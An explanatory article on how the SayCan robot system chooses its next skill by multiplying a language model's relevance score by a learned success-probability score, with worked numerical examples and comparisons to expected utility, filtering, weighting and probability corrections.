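# Choosing robot skills by multiplying a language model's relevance score by a learned feasibility score

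## How a robot chooses its next skill from two scores

Robots that work in kitchens and offices usually have a fixed set of short skills, such as picking up a can, driving to the table, or putting down whatever the gripper holds. People ask for larger things, such as help with a spill, so the system has to turn the request into a sequence of skills. SayCan, a system that Google's robotics researchers built with the robot developer Everyday Robots in 2022, chooses these skills one at a time. At each step, it gives every skill one score for how well the skill suits the request and another for how likely the skill is to succeed in the current scene. It then multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product.

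*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the rule in a system called SayCan, and surveys still treat it as the standard example. *Physical AI* (2026) uses SayCan to illustrate skill selection, alongside planners that search over symbolic actions and systems in which a language model writes a control program.

A *skill* is a short behaviour, trained or scripted, with a text label such as "pick up the sponge". Its *policy* is the controller that turns observations, mostly camera images, into movements while the skill runs. The *selector* is the rule that decides which skill runs next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has an older word, "option", for a behaviour that lasts many time steps, and *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) places SayCan in that tradition. The work is split between a selector and policies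 because, as Shah, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Function Spaces*, reinforcement learning gets worse as tasks get longer, and long tasks often require chaining lower-level skills.

### The vacuum cleaner problem

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about household chores, but they select skills badly when left to write freely. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports two models' replies to "I spilled my drink, can you help?" GPT-3 produced "You could try using a vacuum cleaner", and FLAN, a smaller model tuned to follow instructions, produced an apology for the spill. The first reply is no help if the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner or the robot has no skill for using one, and Ichter and Hausman note that it may also be unsafe. Ahn and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model asked how a robot would bring an apple may answer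 that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one.

A robot may be unable to carry out a proposed step for two reasons. It may lack the skill, such as vacuuming, or it may have the skill but be unable to use it in the current scene. For example, a robot that can pick up sponges can't do so when there is no sponge in front of it. SayCan handles these two problems separately.

To keep the language model inside the repertoire, SayCan has it score phrases instead of writing them. A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each possible next word (strictly, for each token, which is a word or a piece of one). A chatbot writes its reply by choosing from those probabilities. The same numbers can also rate a phrase that somebody wrote in advance. Take "find a sponge". The model gives a probability for "find" coming next after the prompt, then for "a" after "find", then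 for "sponge" after "find a". Multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole phrase, a step that mathematicians call the chain rule:

p(phrase) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Each term also depends on the prompt before the phrase. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 for the three terms, "find a sponge" would score 0.2.

SayCan computes this number, the skill's *language score*, only for the labels of skills on its list, so it cannot choose an unlisted skill such as vacuuming. It treats the score as the probability that the skill is a valid next step for the instruction. The prompt supports this interpretation by presenting planning as a dialogue in which a user makes a request and a robot answers with numbered steps, so that a skill label is a natural continuation.

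The second fault remains because the language score depends on the instruction and the steps so far, and SayCan's language model receives no picture of the room. If someone asks for an apple, the scores for the first step are the same whether the apple is on the counter, out of sight or already in the gripper, even though the right first step differs in each case.

### Affordances, from Gibson to a probability

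The robot still needs an estimate of what the scene allows. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist Gibson made up the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on both the animal and its surroundings. A flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Gibson counted injuries as well as benefits, so the brink of a cliff affords both walking along it and falling off it, and a knife affords both cutting and being cut. He also held that an affordance does not change when the observer's needs change, so a postbox affords posting letters whether or not anyone has a letter to send.

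Roboticists wanted to define affordances in a way that let a machine estimate them. The survey *Affordances in Robotic Tasks*, by Ardón, Pairet and colleagues (2020), finds that robotics work generally defines an affordance as a relation between a target object, an action that is feasible with it, and the effect of that action. *What can I do here?*, by Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), goes further and defines a state as affording an action if taking the action there brings about its intended outcome, to within a chosen precision. This definition explicitly leaves out desirability, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who should be going to bed.

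Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, argued that reinforcement learning already had a suitable mathematical object. A *value function* estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onwards. For a policy π in state s,

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, E is the average over everything that might happen when the robot follows π, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Now suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 at the end if the skill succeeded and 0 in every other case, and set γ to 1 so that nothing is discounted. The sum inside the brackets is then 1 on a successful run and 0 on a failed one. Its average is simply the chance of success, and a value of 0.7 means that the skill should work seven times in ten. A learned value function only approximates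 this, of course, and the approximation can be poor.

SayCan adopts this interpretation. It gives each skill an *affordance score*, which the selector uses as the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. Ahn and colleagues describe it as an estimate of whether the robot will do something if asked. The score comes from a learned value function for some skills and a hand-written rule for others. Together, the scores for all the skills roughly describe the scene in terms of what the robot can do there, an idea that Shah and colleagues had worked out the year before. For example, the scores for picking up an apple and a Red Bull can are high when both are in view, and every picking score is low when the robot is crossing an empty floor.

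This number matches much of Gibson's idea of an affordance. It depends on both the robot's abilities and the room, and it does not change when the request changes. But it leaves out his "good or ill", since a skill that succeeds counts as 1 whether or not the success was a good thing.

### The loop

SayCan starts with an instruction, a list of skills with their labels, and whatever the robot's camera shows. It then repeats the following steps.

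1. The language model scores every label as the next step, given the instruction and the labels of the steps already chosen.
2. The system computes an affordance score for every skill from the current state.
3. It multiplies each skill's two scores to get the *combined score*.
4. The skill with the highest combined score runs, and the scene changes.
5. The system appends that skill's label to the prompt as the next numbered step and goes back to the start.

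The loop ends when the robot selects "done", one of the labels on its list. "Done" has no policy and therefore no success rate to estimate, so Ahn and colleagues set its affordance score to 0.1. That is low enough that a feasible and relevant skill will usually outscore it, but high enough that the robot stops when nothing else is possible.

The robot multiplies the two scores because their product represents the chance that a skill will both succeed and make progress on the instruction. This assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

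After the robot chooses a skill, the loop adds the skill's label to the prompt but not its outcome. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step taken, and only the next round of affordance scores can reflect the slip. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### The robot and its kitchens

The original robot had a mobile base, an arm with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper. Ahn and colleagues ran it in a real office kitchen and in a mock kitchen laid out to match, where they had also trained its skills. The tests used 15 common objects and five places: two counters, a table, a trash can and the spot where the user stood. The language model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Of 101 test instructions in the mock kitchen, the system chose the right skills for 84% and carried out 74%.

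Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills in seven families and used only those that worked well and combined usefully. For picking things up, they trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations and took the value function from reinforcement learning in a simulator. For "go to" and "find", they used conventional navigation software and assumed that the objects' locations were known, so the robot "finds" a sponge by driving to a recorded position rather than searching. It put things down with a scripted motion. They left out knocking objects over, which is rarely useful in a longer task, and used the drawer skills only in a separate experiment because they were not consistent enough.

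The selector can achieve only what the robot's existing skills allow. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a review of language in robots and other embodied agents, classes SayCan among systems that arrange existing capabilities without supplying any motor skills of their own. *Physical AI* likewise notes that the system cannot do a task that requires a skill it lacks. In the spill example, the skills in use did not include wiping, so the best available plan was to bring the user a sponge and leave the wiping to them.

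### A worked example

Suppose a user says, "I spilled my coke, bring me something to clean it up." The robot is standing at a counter with the coke can within reach and no sponge in view. The list has only five labels to keep the example short, and all the numbers are invented.

| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
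| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.27** |
| pick up the coke can | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| go to the table | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would try to "pick up the sponge" and close its gripper on nothing. With only the affordance score, it would drive to the table, which is certain to work but doesn't help the user. It would do the same if the user had asked for an apple, because the affordance scores don't depend on the request. "Find a sponge" ranks second on both scores but has the highest product, more than twice that of the coke can skill.

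On their project page, Ahn and colleagues show a very similar case on the real robot. The language model favoured picking up the sponge, but the affordance score for that skill was low, so the system chose "find a sponge". In a full run involving a spilled coke, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the user and finished with "done". When asked for a replacement drink, it followed the same steps with a coke can.

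The language scores in the table are rescaled to add up to 1 over the five labels, which makes the columns easier to read. This doesn't affect the choice, because multiplying every language score by the same constant leaves the ranking unchanged. An error in a single skill's score can change the choice. "Pick up the sponge" has a language score of 0.45, so it overtakes "find a sponge", whose combined score is 0.27, once its affordance score passes 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.60. If the true affordance score were 0.10 and the value function wrongly gave 0.50, the robot would still choose correctly in this scene, but at 0.65 it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there.

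### The product as the selector's objective

The selector is a higher-level policy that uses the instruction, the steps so far and the scene to choose a skill. It always picks the skill whose two scores have the largest product. That product serves as its objective, although the selector was not trained on a reward for outcomes such as a satisfied user or a dry counter. A consideration can affect what the robot does only if it changes at least one of the scores.

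Suppose there is broken glass on the floor between the robot and the sponge, or a toddler sitting near the route. If the drive would succeed anyway, "find a sponge" keeps its affordance score of 0.90 and still wins with a combined score of 0.27. For such hazards to affect the choice, a designer has to build them into one of the two scores or add another. Ahn and colleagues built in distance by basing the affordance score of navigation skills on how far away the target is. Distance then affects the choice, but the score is no longer strictly a chance of success.

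Other parts of the system do address safety. During training, human raters marked episodes in which the robot collided with its surroundings, and the team excluded those episodes from the data for the imitation policies. This affects how the arm moves during a skill, but it doesn't help the selector choose between skills. Ichter and Hausman count it as a safety benefit that the language model can only choose among preselected responses, and this does rule out the vacuum cleaner. But a skill can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, and a fixed list can't distinguish between the two. The language score may help a little if the model's training text makes a harmful step an unlikely continuation, but it can't reflect circumstances the prompt leaves out. If a small child asks the robot for the knife on the counter, the prompt contains the request but doesn't mention the child.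 The knife is within reach, so "pick up the knife" can score well on both relevance and feasibility.

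## What the product assumes and what it leaves out

A selector should ideally rank skills by the chance that running each one now would bring the user's request closer to completion. Neither of SayCan's scores measures that chance, so the rule has to build it out of both. A skill either succeeds or fails, and the chance of progress is the sum over those two cases:

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress | success) + P(failure) × P(progress | failure)

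The bar means "given that". This equation holds for any skill and any request. Ahn and colleagues then put the affordance score in place of P(success), the language score in place of P(progress | success), and zero in place of P(progress | failure). The failure case drops out, which leaves

P(progress) ∝ affordance score × language score

where ∝ means "proportional to", which is enough for a ranking.

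The affordance score replaces the true chance of success, and its accuracy depends on training and calibration. The other two replacements are assumptions about kitchens and requests, and both fail in some ordinary cases.

The product also tacitly assumes that a successful skill's usefulness doesn't depend on the scene. It should, but the language score depends only on the request and the steps so far. A robot that is already at the table will succeed at "go to the table" every time and achieve nothing by it. Ahn and colleagues add a rule against repeating a skill whose goal the robot has already reached. They apply it by capping the affordance score, so they lower a feasibility score to correct an error about usefulness. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, also splits a skill's score into usefulness and feasibility, but its usefulness term depends on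 the robot's starting state and the rewards from earlier skills as well as on the instruction. That version follows exactly from the chain rule, and the approximation comes from using a language model to estimate the usefulness term from a text prompt.

### Likely text and useful steps

A language model estimates how likely a phrase is to come next, which differs from how likely a step is to help. The probabilities of all possible continuations must sum to 1, but several steps can be useful at once. If someone asks for a sponge and also wants a soda can thrown away, Ahn and colleagues accept a plan that starts with either job. Both first steps are almost certain to help, yet the model can't give both of them a probability above 0.5.

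Splitting the language score among similar skills can change the robot's choice. Suppose a user asks for any fruit and the kitchen has five kinds. The five "find" skills might get a language score of 0.15 each, while "go to the table" has no similar alternatives and gets 0.20. If all six skills are equally feasible, the robot drives to the table, although any of the "find" skills would have been better.

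Phrases that aren't on the list also compete for the language model's probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also correct but isn't an option, so "whirlpool bath" scores poorly. In another example, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

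A skill label can lose probability to its paraphrases in the same way. "Find a sponge" competes with "get a sponge", "fetch a sponge" and "look for a sponge", whether or not the robot has skills with those names. Rescaling the scores over the listed labels doesn't correct this, because labels with more paraphrases lose a larger share.

### When failure costs something

Setting P(progress | failure) to zero assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, which is sometimes too pessimistic. *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025) describes an object-collecting robot and a scoring method that gives credit for partial success when a command fails after the robot has collected some of the objects.

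More often, the product is too high for a step that can no longer help. The prompt lists each step even if it failed, so the language model will favour taking the sponge to the user after the robot has dropped it. Driving to the user is still feasible, and putting something down always has an affordance score of 1.0 in the settings that Ahn and colleagues list, so the robot can finish the whole plan with an empty gripper.

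Failures can also do damage, and the product has no place for it. Decision theory has a standard alternative, *expected utility*, which weighs each outcome's value by its probability. Give a step of progress a value of 1 and let c be the cost of a failure in the same units. Then

expected utility = affordance score × language score − (1 − affordance score) × c

If c is zero for every skill, this is just the product. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks for juice, and the robot can reach both a full glass and a closed carton.

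| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Product | Cost of failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the glass of juice | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.40** | 3 | −0.20 |
| pick up the juice carton | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.1 | **0.35** |

The glass has the higher product. But dropping it leaves broken glass and juice on the floor, and in the table the penalty for that is three times the value of a useful step. At a failure rate of 20%, this lowers the glass's score by 0.60. Dropping the carton does very little harm, so the carton has the higher expected utility. The two skills would tie if the penalty for a dropped glass were 0.25, a quarter of the value of one useful step, and any larger penalty favours the carton.

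Expected utility can also be negative, in which case the robot would do better not to act. A product of two probabilities can't be negative, so it can't represent such cases.

If the designer adds a penalty for failure, each kind of failure needs its own penalty, because a single one can make the robot choose safe skills over useful ones. With the same penalty c for every skill, the formula ranks skills by affordance score × (language score + c). In the spilled-coke example, "find a sponge" scored 0.30 on language and 0.90 on affordance, and "go to the table" scored 0.08 and 1.0. When c exceeds 1.9, the formula ranks "go to the table" higher because it can't fail, even though it doesn't help.

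Subtracting a penalty for harm also requires the language score to be a real probability of progress. Rescaling all the language scores doesn't change how the product ranks skills, but it does change their size relative to the penalty. If the language scores in the juice example were ten times smaller, the same broken glass would count ten times as much against them. SayCan's derivation only gives a score proportional to the chance of progress, so the language score would also need to be calibrated before the subtraction meant much.

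Some robots do plan with costs. The planner in *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* simulates different ways of doing a task, assigns each action a cost, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. In robotic assembly, *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) uses logs of past runs to estimate how often each step fails, and includes these failure rates in the planner's cost estimates. The planner could then add a camera check before a risky step or choose a less worn brick, although for now people make these changes by hand. Expected utility also depends on how bad each failure is, which a log of failed steps doesn't record.

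Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, kept the product and added a third factor, a learned estimate of how much an action helps reach the goal soon. They trained it on successful expert plans. The last action in a plan gets a target of 1, and each earlier action gets the next one's target multiplied by a discount below 1. Actions taken from unrelated plans get a target of 0.

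When the language model Vicuna chose one action at a time, adding the payoff raised the number of successful plans from 81 to 88 out of 100 in a grid-world game and from 49 to 52 in a household simulator. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the small gain may come from avoiding irreversible states, such as a broken egg. This is plausible, but the payoff lies between 0 and 1, so a low payoff can make the robot less likely to break the egg but can't make breaking it score worse than doing nothing. The training data also had no examples of what a failure leads to, because the expert plans had all succeeded.

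### A second derivation, and a missing division

*Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar product for a system that builds each command token by token instead of choosing from a fixed list. The paper derives the probability of a phrase w given both the scene s and the instruction i as follows.

1. Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, gives p(w | s, i) = p(s, i | w) × p(w) / p(s, i).
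2. Assume that the scene and the instruction are independent once the phrase is fixed. Then p(s, i | w) = p(s | w) × p(i | w).
3. Apply Bayes' rule to each of those two terms. This gives p(w | s, i) = [p(w | i) × p(w | s) / p(w)] × [p(s) × p(i) / p(s, i)].
4. The second bracket doesn't contain w, so it is the same for every phrase and can't affect the ranking. What remains is p(w | i) × p(w | s) / p(w).
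5. Assume that p(w), the probability of the phrase without any instruction or scene, is the same for every phrase. Dropping it leaves p(w | i) × p(w | s).

Huang and colleagues also assume that the scene and the instruction are independent overall. That would make the second bracket equal to 1, but ranking doesn't require this assumption because the bracket is constant either way.

The independence assumption in step 2 matters more. The scene and the instruction are still linked after the skill's phrase is fixed. If the phrase is "pick up the coke can" and the can is empty, the user probably wanted to throw something away. If the can is full, the user probably wanted a drink. Suppose a thirsty user asks for a drink and the only can in reach is empty. The language score is high because coke suits the request, and the affordance score is high because the can is easy to grasp. The robot therefore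 delivers an empty can, even though each score is reasonable by itself.

Step 5 is false for any realistic list, since some phrases are much more common than others. Suppose a user asks for something fruity to drink. The phrase "pick up the coke can" has a probability of 0.20 after this request and 0.10 without it, while "pick up the lime soda" has 0.12 and 0.02. If both actions are equally feasible, the product is higher for the coke, because its phrase was more common to begin with. Restoring the division by p(w) measures how much the request raised each probability. The coke then gets 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 and the lime soda gets 0.12 / 0.02 = 6, so the lime soda ranks first.

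The same division appears in *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013), where the rule for combining two experts' opinions, under standard independence assumptions, is to multiply their probabilities and divide by the prior. Each expert's opinion already includes the prior, so multiplying without dividing would count the prior twice.

SayCan has this problem to a somewhat lesser degree because its affordance score is the chance that a skill succeeds, and the chance of grasping a lime soda doesn't depend on how often people write about lime soda. Commonness therefore enters SayCan's product once, through the language score. The same is largely true of the value functions and hand-written rules that Huang and colleagues use as scene scores in their experiments, although their derivation treats these scores as probabilities of phrases.

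Even counting it once may be too much, as the "U.S. of A." example suggests. Holtzman and colleagues correct for it by dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". They use a neutral prompt because a model's estimates vary wildly without any context. A robot could do the equivalent by scoring every label a second time with the user's request left blank.

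The correction doesn't always help. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier half of another science test. These results come from multiple-choice questions and models from 2019 and 2020, so anyone applying the correction to a skill list would have to test it there. Some of the language model's preference may also be useful. If people in an office ask for coke far more often than for lime soda, coke is the better guess when the request is vague, and the division discards that information.

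### Weights, vetoes and averages

Multiplying two scores is the same as adding their logarithms, which makes it easy to give them unequal weights:

log(combined score) = α × log(language score) + β × log(affordance score)

Setting α and β to 1 gives SayCan's rule. Only their ratio affects the ranking, so α can stay at 1 while β varies. At β = 0 the robot chooses by the language model's score alone, and as β grows it increasingly favours the skills most likely to succeed.

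Statisticians call this kind of weighted combination a *logarithmic opinion pool* when the inputs are probability distributions over the same outcomes. In *Combining probability distributions* (2015), the weights represent how reliable each opinion is. By that reasoning, a designer who distrusts the value functions should lower β.

The exact weight β hardly matters in the spilled-coke example, where "find a sponge" wins for any β between about 0.18 and 12.5. Below that range the robot tries to grasp the missing sponge, and above it the robot drives to the table. The juice example is more sensitive to β. Squaring the affordance scores (β = 2) gives the glass 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.320 and the carton 0.40 × 0.81 = 0.324, so the carton narrowly wins.

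A larger β does not fully replace a penalty for failure, because it applies to every skill alike. A robot that avoids risky attempts to handle glasses will also avoid risky attempts to handle sponges. A larger β also changes when the robot stops, because squaring the fixed affordance score of 0.1 for "done" lowers it to 0.01.

Scaling every skill's score by the same factor doesn't affect which skill wins, but an error in one skill's score can change the winner if it exceeds the ratio between the top two scores. In the spilled-coke example, that ratio is 0.27 / 0.12 = 2.25, and two modest errors can multiply to that amount. If "find a sponge" scored 0.20 on language instead of 0.30, and 0.60 on affordance instead of 0.90, each score would be too low by a factor of 1.5. The product would fall to 0.12 and tie with picking up the coke can.

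A feasibility score of zero rules out a skill, however high its language score. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a property of logarithmic pools that weighted averages lack. Similarly, *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) describes the outcome that wins a product as the one least objectionable to all the experts (the models being multiplied).

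In SayCan, only the affordance score can rule out a skill entirely. Language models normally give every phrase a nonzero probability, but Ahn and colleagues set the affordance score for picking something up to exactly 0 whenever the value function's output is 0.2 or lower. This stops the robot from grasping at objects that aren't there. But if the value function's output is that low for a sponge in plain view, the robot won't pick it up however clearly the user asks.

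Huang and colleagues use a softer version. In a simulated packing task, their safety rule gives commands that mention knives or red boxes a score just above zero, so that the combined probability never reaches zero. The robot can still rank its options when all of them break the rule, but it could choose a forbidden object if every alternative scored even lower. For a user's preferences, they use weights of 0.5 for commands that mention a preferred object and 0.1 for the rest, a fivefold advantage that a strong enough language score can overcome.

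Averaging the two scores would remove the veto and make the rule less sensitive to errors. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) compared ways of merging several classifiers and found that adding their outputs worked best. *Error sensitivity*, a short analysis of weighted averages, shows that this can happen because averaging dampens the errors in the individual estimates.

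But those classifiers all estimate the same thing, so one can make up for another's mistake. A robot's two scores measure different things, and a skill's high chance of success doesn't make up for its being irrelevant. In the spilled-coke example, the two scores average 0.60 for "find a sponge" and 0.54 for "go to the table". If the affordance score for finding the sponge fell from 0.90 to 0.75, its average would fall to 0.525, and a robot choosing by average would drive to the table. With multiplication, the robot would still look for the sponge, which would score 0.225 against 0.12 for the next-highest skill.

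### Multiplying or filtering

A simpler rule uses the affordance score only as a filter. The robot discards every skill whose affordance score is below a threshold, say 0.5, and runs the remaining skill with the highest language score. "Done" needs an exemption, or the robot would never stop. Classical planners work in a similar way, considering an action only if its preconditions hold.

Ahn and colleagues also tested the language model's scores without the feasibility scores. In the mock kitchen, language alone gave the right plan for 67% of instructions, compared with 84% for the product of the two scores. On 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, the figures were 18% and 64%. The robot clearly needs some measure of feasibility, but this comparison doesn't show that multiplying by it is better than using it as a filter.

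Multiplying the scores works better than filtering by an affordance threshold when differences in affordance above the threshold reflect real differences in the chance of success. Suppose one skill scores 0.50 on language and 0.55 on affordance, and another scores 0.45 and 0.95. Both pass the filter, so the filtering rule runs the first because its language score is higher, but that skill fails almost half the time. The products are 0.28 and 0.43, so multiplying selects the second skill, which is slightly less relevant but much more likely to succeed.

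Filtering works better than multiplying when the value function separates possible skills from impossible ones but its finer differences are noise. Suppose two skills each have a true success rate of 0.90, but the value function gives them 0.70 and 0.95 because of the lighting. With language scores of 0.50 and 0.40, the product favors the less relevant skill, 0.38 to 0.35. A filter chooses the more relevant one as long as both feasibility scores pass its threshold, because it ignores any other difference between them. However, if a score is close to the threshold, the robot's choice can change from one camera image to the next.

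A filter also helps when the language model strongly favours a step that is unlikely to succeed. A skill with a language score of 0.90 and an affordance score of 0.10 has a product of 0.09, which beats a harmless skill with scores of 0.08 and 1.0. The robot would then attempt a skill that fails nine times in ten, while an affordance threshold of 0.5 would rule it out. If the affordance scores are well calibrated, the threshold also limits how often the chosen skill fails, and a designer can set it higher for skills whose failures do more damage. For example, a threshold of 0.95 for glasses and 0.5 for everything else would make the robot take the juice carton, without anyone having to assign a numerical penalty to broken glass.

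A robot can also combine the two rules by discarding skills below the threshold and ranking the rest by the product of their two scores. SayCan does something similar for skills that pick things up. It sets value-function outputs of 0.2 or less to 0 and outputs of 0.5 or more to 1, so only those in between give a graded score.

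## Writing the skill list and scoring it with a language model

A robot needs a language score for every skill, whether it multiplies that score by the feasibility score or uses one of the two as a filter. The language score depends on the name the designer gives the skill and on the prompt that comes before that name.

Ahn and colleagues built most skill names, such as "find a sponge", "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table", from a few templates. Their prompt opens with the robot introducing itself as a worker in an office kitchen, then gives worked examples. In one, a person asks how the robot would get a sponge from the counter and put it in the sink, and the robot answers with five numbered steps, ending with "done". The real request comes after the final example, and the model scores every skill name as a candidate for the next numbered step.

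The designer can add a skill later by putting its name on the list, supplying an affordance score and adding an example of its use to the prompt. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills this way, with three new examples. The selector planned all 21 drawer requests correctly and did no worse on other requests. However, the robot completed only 33% of the drawer tasks, mainly because it failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully.

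### How a name can change the choice

A name's language score is a product of probabilities, none above 1, so adding words to the end of a name cannot raise its score. Suppose the designer of the spilled-coke robot renames "find a sponge" as "find a sponge for cleaning" without changing the skill itself. If each of the two new words is one token with a probability of 0.5, the language score falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075.

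| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the coke can | 0.15 | 0.80 | **0.12** |
| go to the table | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| find a sponge for cleaning | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.068 |
| pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The right skill drops from first place to third, and the robot picks up the coke can.

Real models show effects of this size. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence about why a bar had closed. GPT-3 assigned "It was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the second answer is about 55 times less likely, though it explains the closing just as well.

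Skill descriptions also need correct grammar. If software fills in the template "find a ___", it will produce "find a apple". People rarely write "apple" straight after "a", so the model gives the word a low probability, which puts the apple skill at a disadvantage in every request. Ahn and colleagues warn about this and about misspelled names, but such errors are easy to miss, and their own published prompts contain "find an dried fruit" and "find a jalapeno chips".

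Mistakes in the user's request do much less harm, because every label follows the same request. The test instructions included deliberate typos such as "ppsi" and "chpis". Ahn and colleagues also found that planning was almost as good when requests were in Chinese, French or Spanish instead of English.

### Correcting for length and wording

One remedy for long names is *length normalisation*, which replaces the total log-probability of a name with its average per token:

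normalised score = [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)] / n

Ranking by this average is the same as ranking by the nth root of the language score, where n is the number of tokens in the phrase. Holtzman and colleagues describe averaging as standard practice and suggest two reasons why it often works. Models may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant words at each step, and this error builds up over a long phrase. The number of tokens may also roughly indicate how rare a phrase is, in which case averaging partly corrects for rarity.

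Even with averaging, the renamed sponge skill scores slightly lower than the coke can skill. If we treat the scores in the table as raw probabilities and each word as one token, the averages are the fifth root of 0.075 for the sponge, which is 0.596, and the fifth root of 0.15 for the coke can, which is 0.684. Multiplying these by the affordance scores gives 0.536 for the sponge and 0.547 for the coke can. The added words pull the sponge's average down because they have probabilities of 0.5, while the original three words averaged about 0.67.

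"Go to the table" also rises to 0.532, almost level with the other two. Taking a root pushes all the multi-word language scores towards 1 and leaves the affordance scores unchanged, so a designer who normalises for length also gives feasibility more weight, perhaps without meaning to. In the weighted version of the rule, this is the same as setting α to 1/n, with a different n for each skill.

Dividing by the prior probability p(w), which the derivation of Grounded Decoding drops, handles this case better. Suppose that with the request left blank, "find a sponge" has a probability of 0.05 and the two extra words again have 0.5 each, so the longer name has a prior of 0.0125. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 for the short name and 0.075 / 0.0125 = 6 for the long one, so the extra words cancel out. They cancel exactly only if they are equally predictable with and without the request.

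Holtzman and colleagues compared these methods on 16 sets of test questions. Division gave the best or joint best result on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the size of the model. But on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible continuation of a passage, the largest GPT-3 model got 77.2% right with length normalisation, 57.6% with raw probabilities and 53.5% with division.

Later work found that the best method also depends on how the model was trained. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They first worked out when competing wordings could change an answer. Any probability not assigned to the listed answers went to other text, and in the worst case all of it went to paraphrases of the runner-up. For example, if the only two listed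 answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, adding the remaining 0.10 to the runner-up would raise it to only 0.45, so competing wordings can't have changed the result.

A similar check works for the product of two scores. A designer can add all the missing probability to each rival skill's language-model probability in turn, multiply by that skill's affordance score, and see whether the result exceeds the winner's score. In the original spilled-coke example, "find a sponge" passes as long as the five labels together hold more than about 84% of the model's probability. The software has already computed the numbers needed, so the designer could log the check at every step. The check requires that no label be the beginning of another, because the sum would otherwise count some text twice.

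The simplest way to make a model put more of its probability on the listed options is to include them in the prompt. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the answers as a lettered list, included one worked example and asked for a letter, every model put nearly all its probability on the listed letters. This didn't always improve accuracy. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict the next token, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options. The two strongest models in the test, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, needed the options in the prompt to do their best.

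Dividing by the prior always raised accuracy when the options were hidden, but it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that dividing by the prior penalises an answer that suits many questions. On a robot, that could hurt a step like "bring it to you", which belongs in the plan for many requests.

They recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and dividing the probabilities for models trained only to predict the next token, and using a lettered list without division for models tuned to follow instructions. SayCan's prompt shows worked examples but no list of options, and its algorithm uses the raw probabilities. By this advice, a designer moving from PaLM to an instruction-tuned model should also change the prompt format. However, the evidence comes from questions with four or five answers, and a robot may have hundreds of skills.

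Neither correction calibrates the language score, so steps scored 0.7 won't necessarily be right 70% of the time. A ratio such as 6 isn't a probability, and using it changes the meaning of any fixed number in the rest of the rule, such as a threshold on the combined score.

### What the examples in the prompt do

To tune the prompt without running a robot, Ahn and colleagues built a text-only simulator. It takes a request and the correct sequence of skills, generates affordance scores for those skills and some distracting ones, and checks whether the selector recovers the correct sequence. The generated scores are consistent with that sequence. They tested 50 requests with different numbers of examples in the prompt.

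| Examples in the prompt | Correct steps, with or without "done" | Correct steps, ending in "done" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 64% |
| 2 | 76% | 68% |
| 4 | 84% | 82% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 17 | 88% | 88% |

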